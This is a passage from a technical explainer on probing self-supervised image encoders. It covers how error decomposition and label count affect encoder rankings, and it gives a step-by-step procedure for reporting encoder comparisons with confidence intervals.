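Usability error accounts for the whole gap. More labels would therefore not fix MAE's low linear score, since the probe can't separate the classes even on the images it was trained on. The split doesn't show whether MAE has lost the information or stores it in a non-linear form, because either would raise the usability error. Repeating the procedure with an MLP could help, but a large enough MLP can memorise the training images, which would bring the estimated usability error close to zero for any encoder.

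Across 169 encoders, usability mattered most when labels were plentiful and probe generalisation when they were scarce. This explains why encoders change rank as the number of labels changes. A wide ResNet-50 trained with SwAV scores 76% with all of ImageNet's labels, compared with 74% for a ViT-L trained with MSN, but with three labels per class it scores 37% compared with 63%. SwAV's features are more usable, but a probe on them generalises worse.

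The number of features has a similar effect within one encoder. Using 384 features instead of 1,536 from a small vision transformer trained with Mugs lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 77.0% with all the labels, but raised it from 49.6% to 57.9% with three labels per class.

The four parts add up to the ordinary linear error, so the overall ranking stays the same. The evaluator must choose a kind of head and find a supervised network of the same architecture. The main limitation, which Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, is that the probe's training images must be among those used to pretrain the encoder. This rules out many comparisons that users care about, such as how well an ImageNet encoder will do on medical images.

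### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use description length, mainly to find out what a single model encodes. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies online coding and control tasks to a time-series model. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both include a description-length probe. Surplus description length now appears mostly in work by Donoway and colleagues on fine-tuning.

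Pareto probing, loss-capacity curves and the four-part split don't appear to have become standard for ranking encoders. The 2026 benchmarks by Ledneva, Pang and Lehmann and their colleagues rank encoders by the scores of one or two heads.

### How to report a comparison

An evaluator can show where rankings cross without using any of these measures by publishing the scores used to compute them. The procedure below also guards against the faults described in earlier sections.

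1. **Purpose.** State how the encoders will be used, and decide before training how small a difference is too small to matter (one percentage point, for example).
2. **Heads.** Train a linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer on the same vectors. If the encoder produces patches or frames, add an attentive probe. If users will fine-tune the encoder, include fine-tuning. Standardise the features, and give every combination of encoder and head the same search over learning rates and penalties.
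3. **Sample sizes.** Use at least three, such as 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels, and include the number that a typical user will have. Draw several random subsets at the smaller sizes. Publish the cross-entropy as well as the accuracy, so that readers can calculate description lengths or set their own targets.
4. **Controls.** Run the same heads on random vectors, on the raw input, and on an untrained encoder of the same design. Keep related examples, such as recordings from one patient, on the same side of the split between training and test data.
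5. **Weights.** Check that each encoder has loaded its pretrained weights. Johny and Sankoorikal found that released code for a study of brain recordings skipped this step by default before further self-supervised training. The study's comparison was therefore between a pretrained encoder and a mostly random one.
6. **Uncertainty.** For each pair of encoders, calculate an interval for the difference on the same test examples. Include the variation between seeds and training subsets, and correct for the number of pairs.

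Testing three heads at three sample sizes with five seeds each takes 45 training runs per encoder, plus the hyperparameter search. This is practical for frozen encoders if the evaluator stores the features.

The evaluator can call two representations tied, for a given head and sample size, if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin chosen at the start. One is ahead if its lead is larger than the margin and the 95% interval excludes zero. If neither condition holds, the comparison is unresolved. With a margin of one point, three invented comparisons would come out like this:

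| Lead | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.6 to 1.0 | Tied |
| 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.6 to 3.4 | First is ahead |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | −1.2 to 2.8 | −1.6 to 3.2 | Unresolved |

If one representation's lead over another is smaller than the margin, the two count as tied for the stated purpose, even when a very precise test shows that the lead is real. They are tied overall only if they tie under every head and sample size that matters to the user. If one is ahead under a linear probe and the other under an MLP, the evaluator should publish both orders, because averaging the two scores could make the representations look equal.
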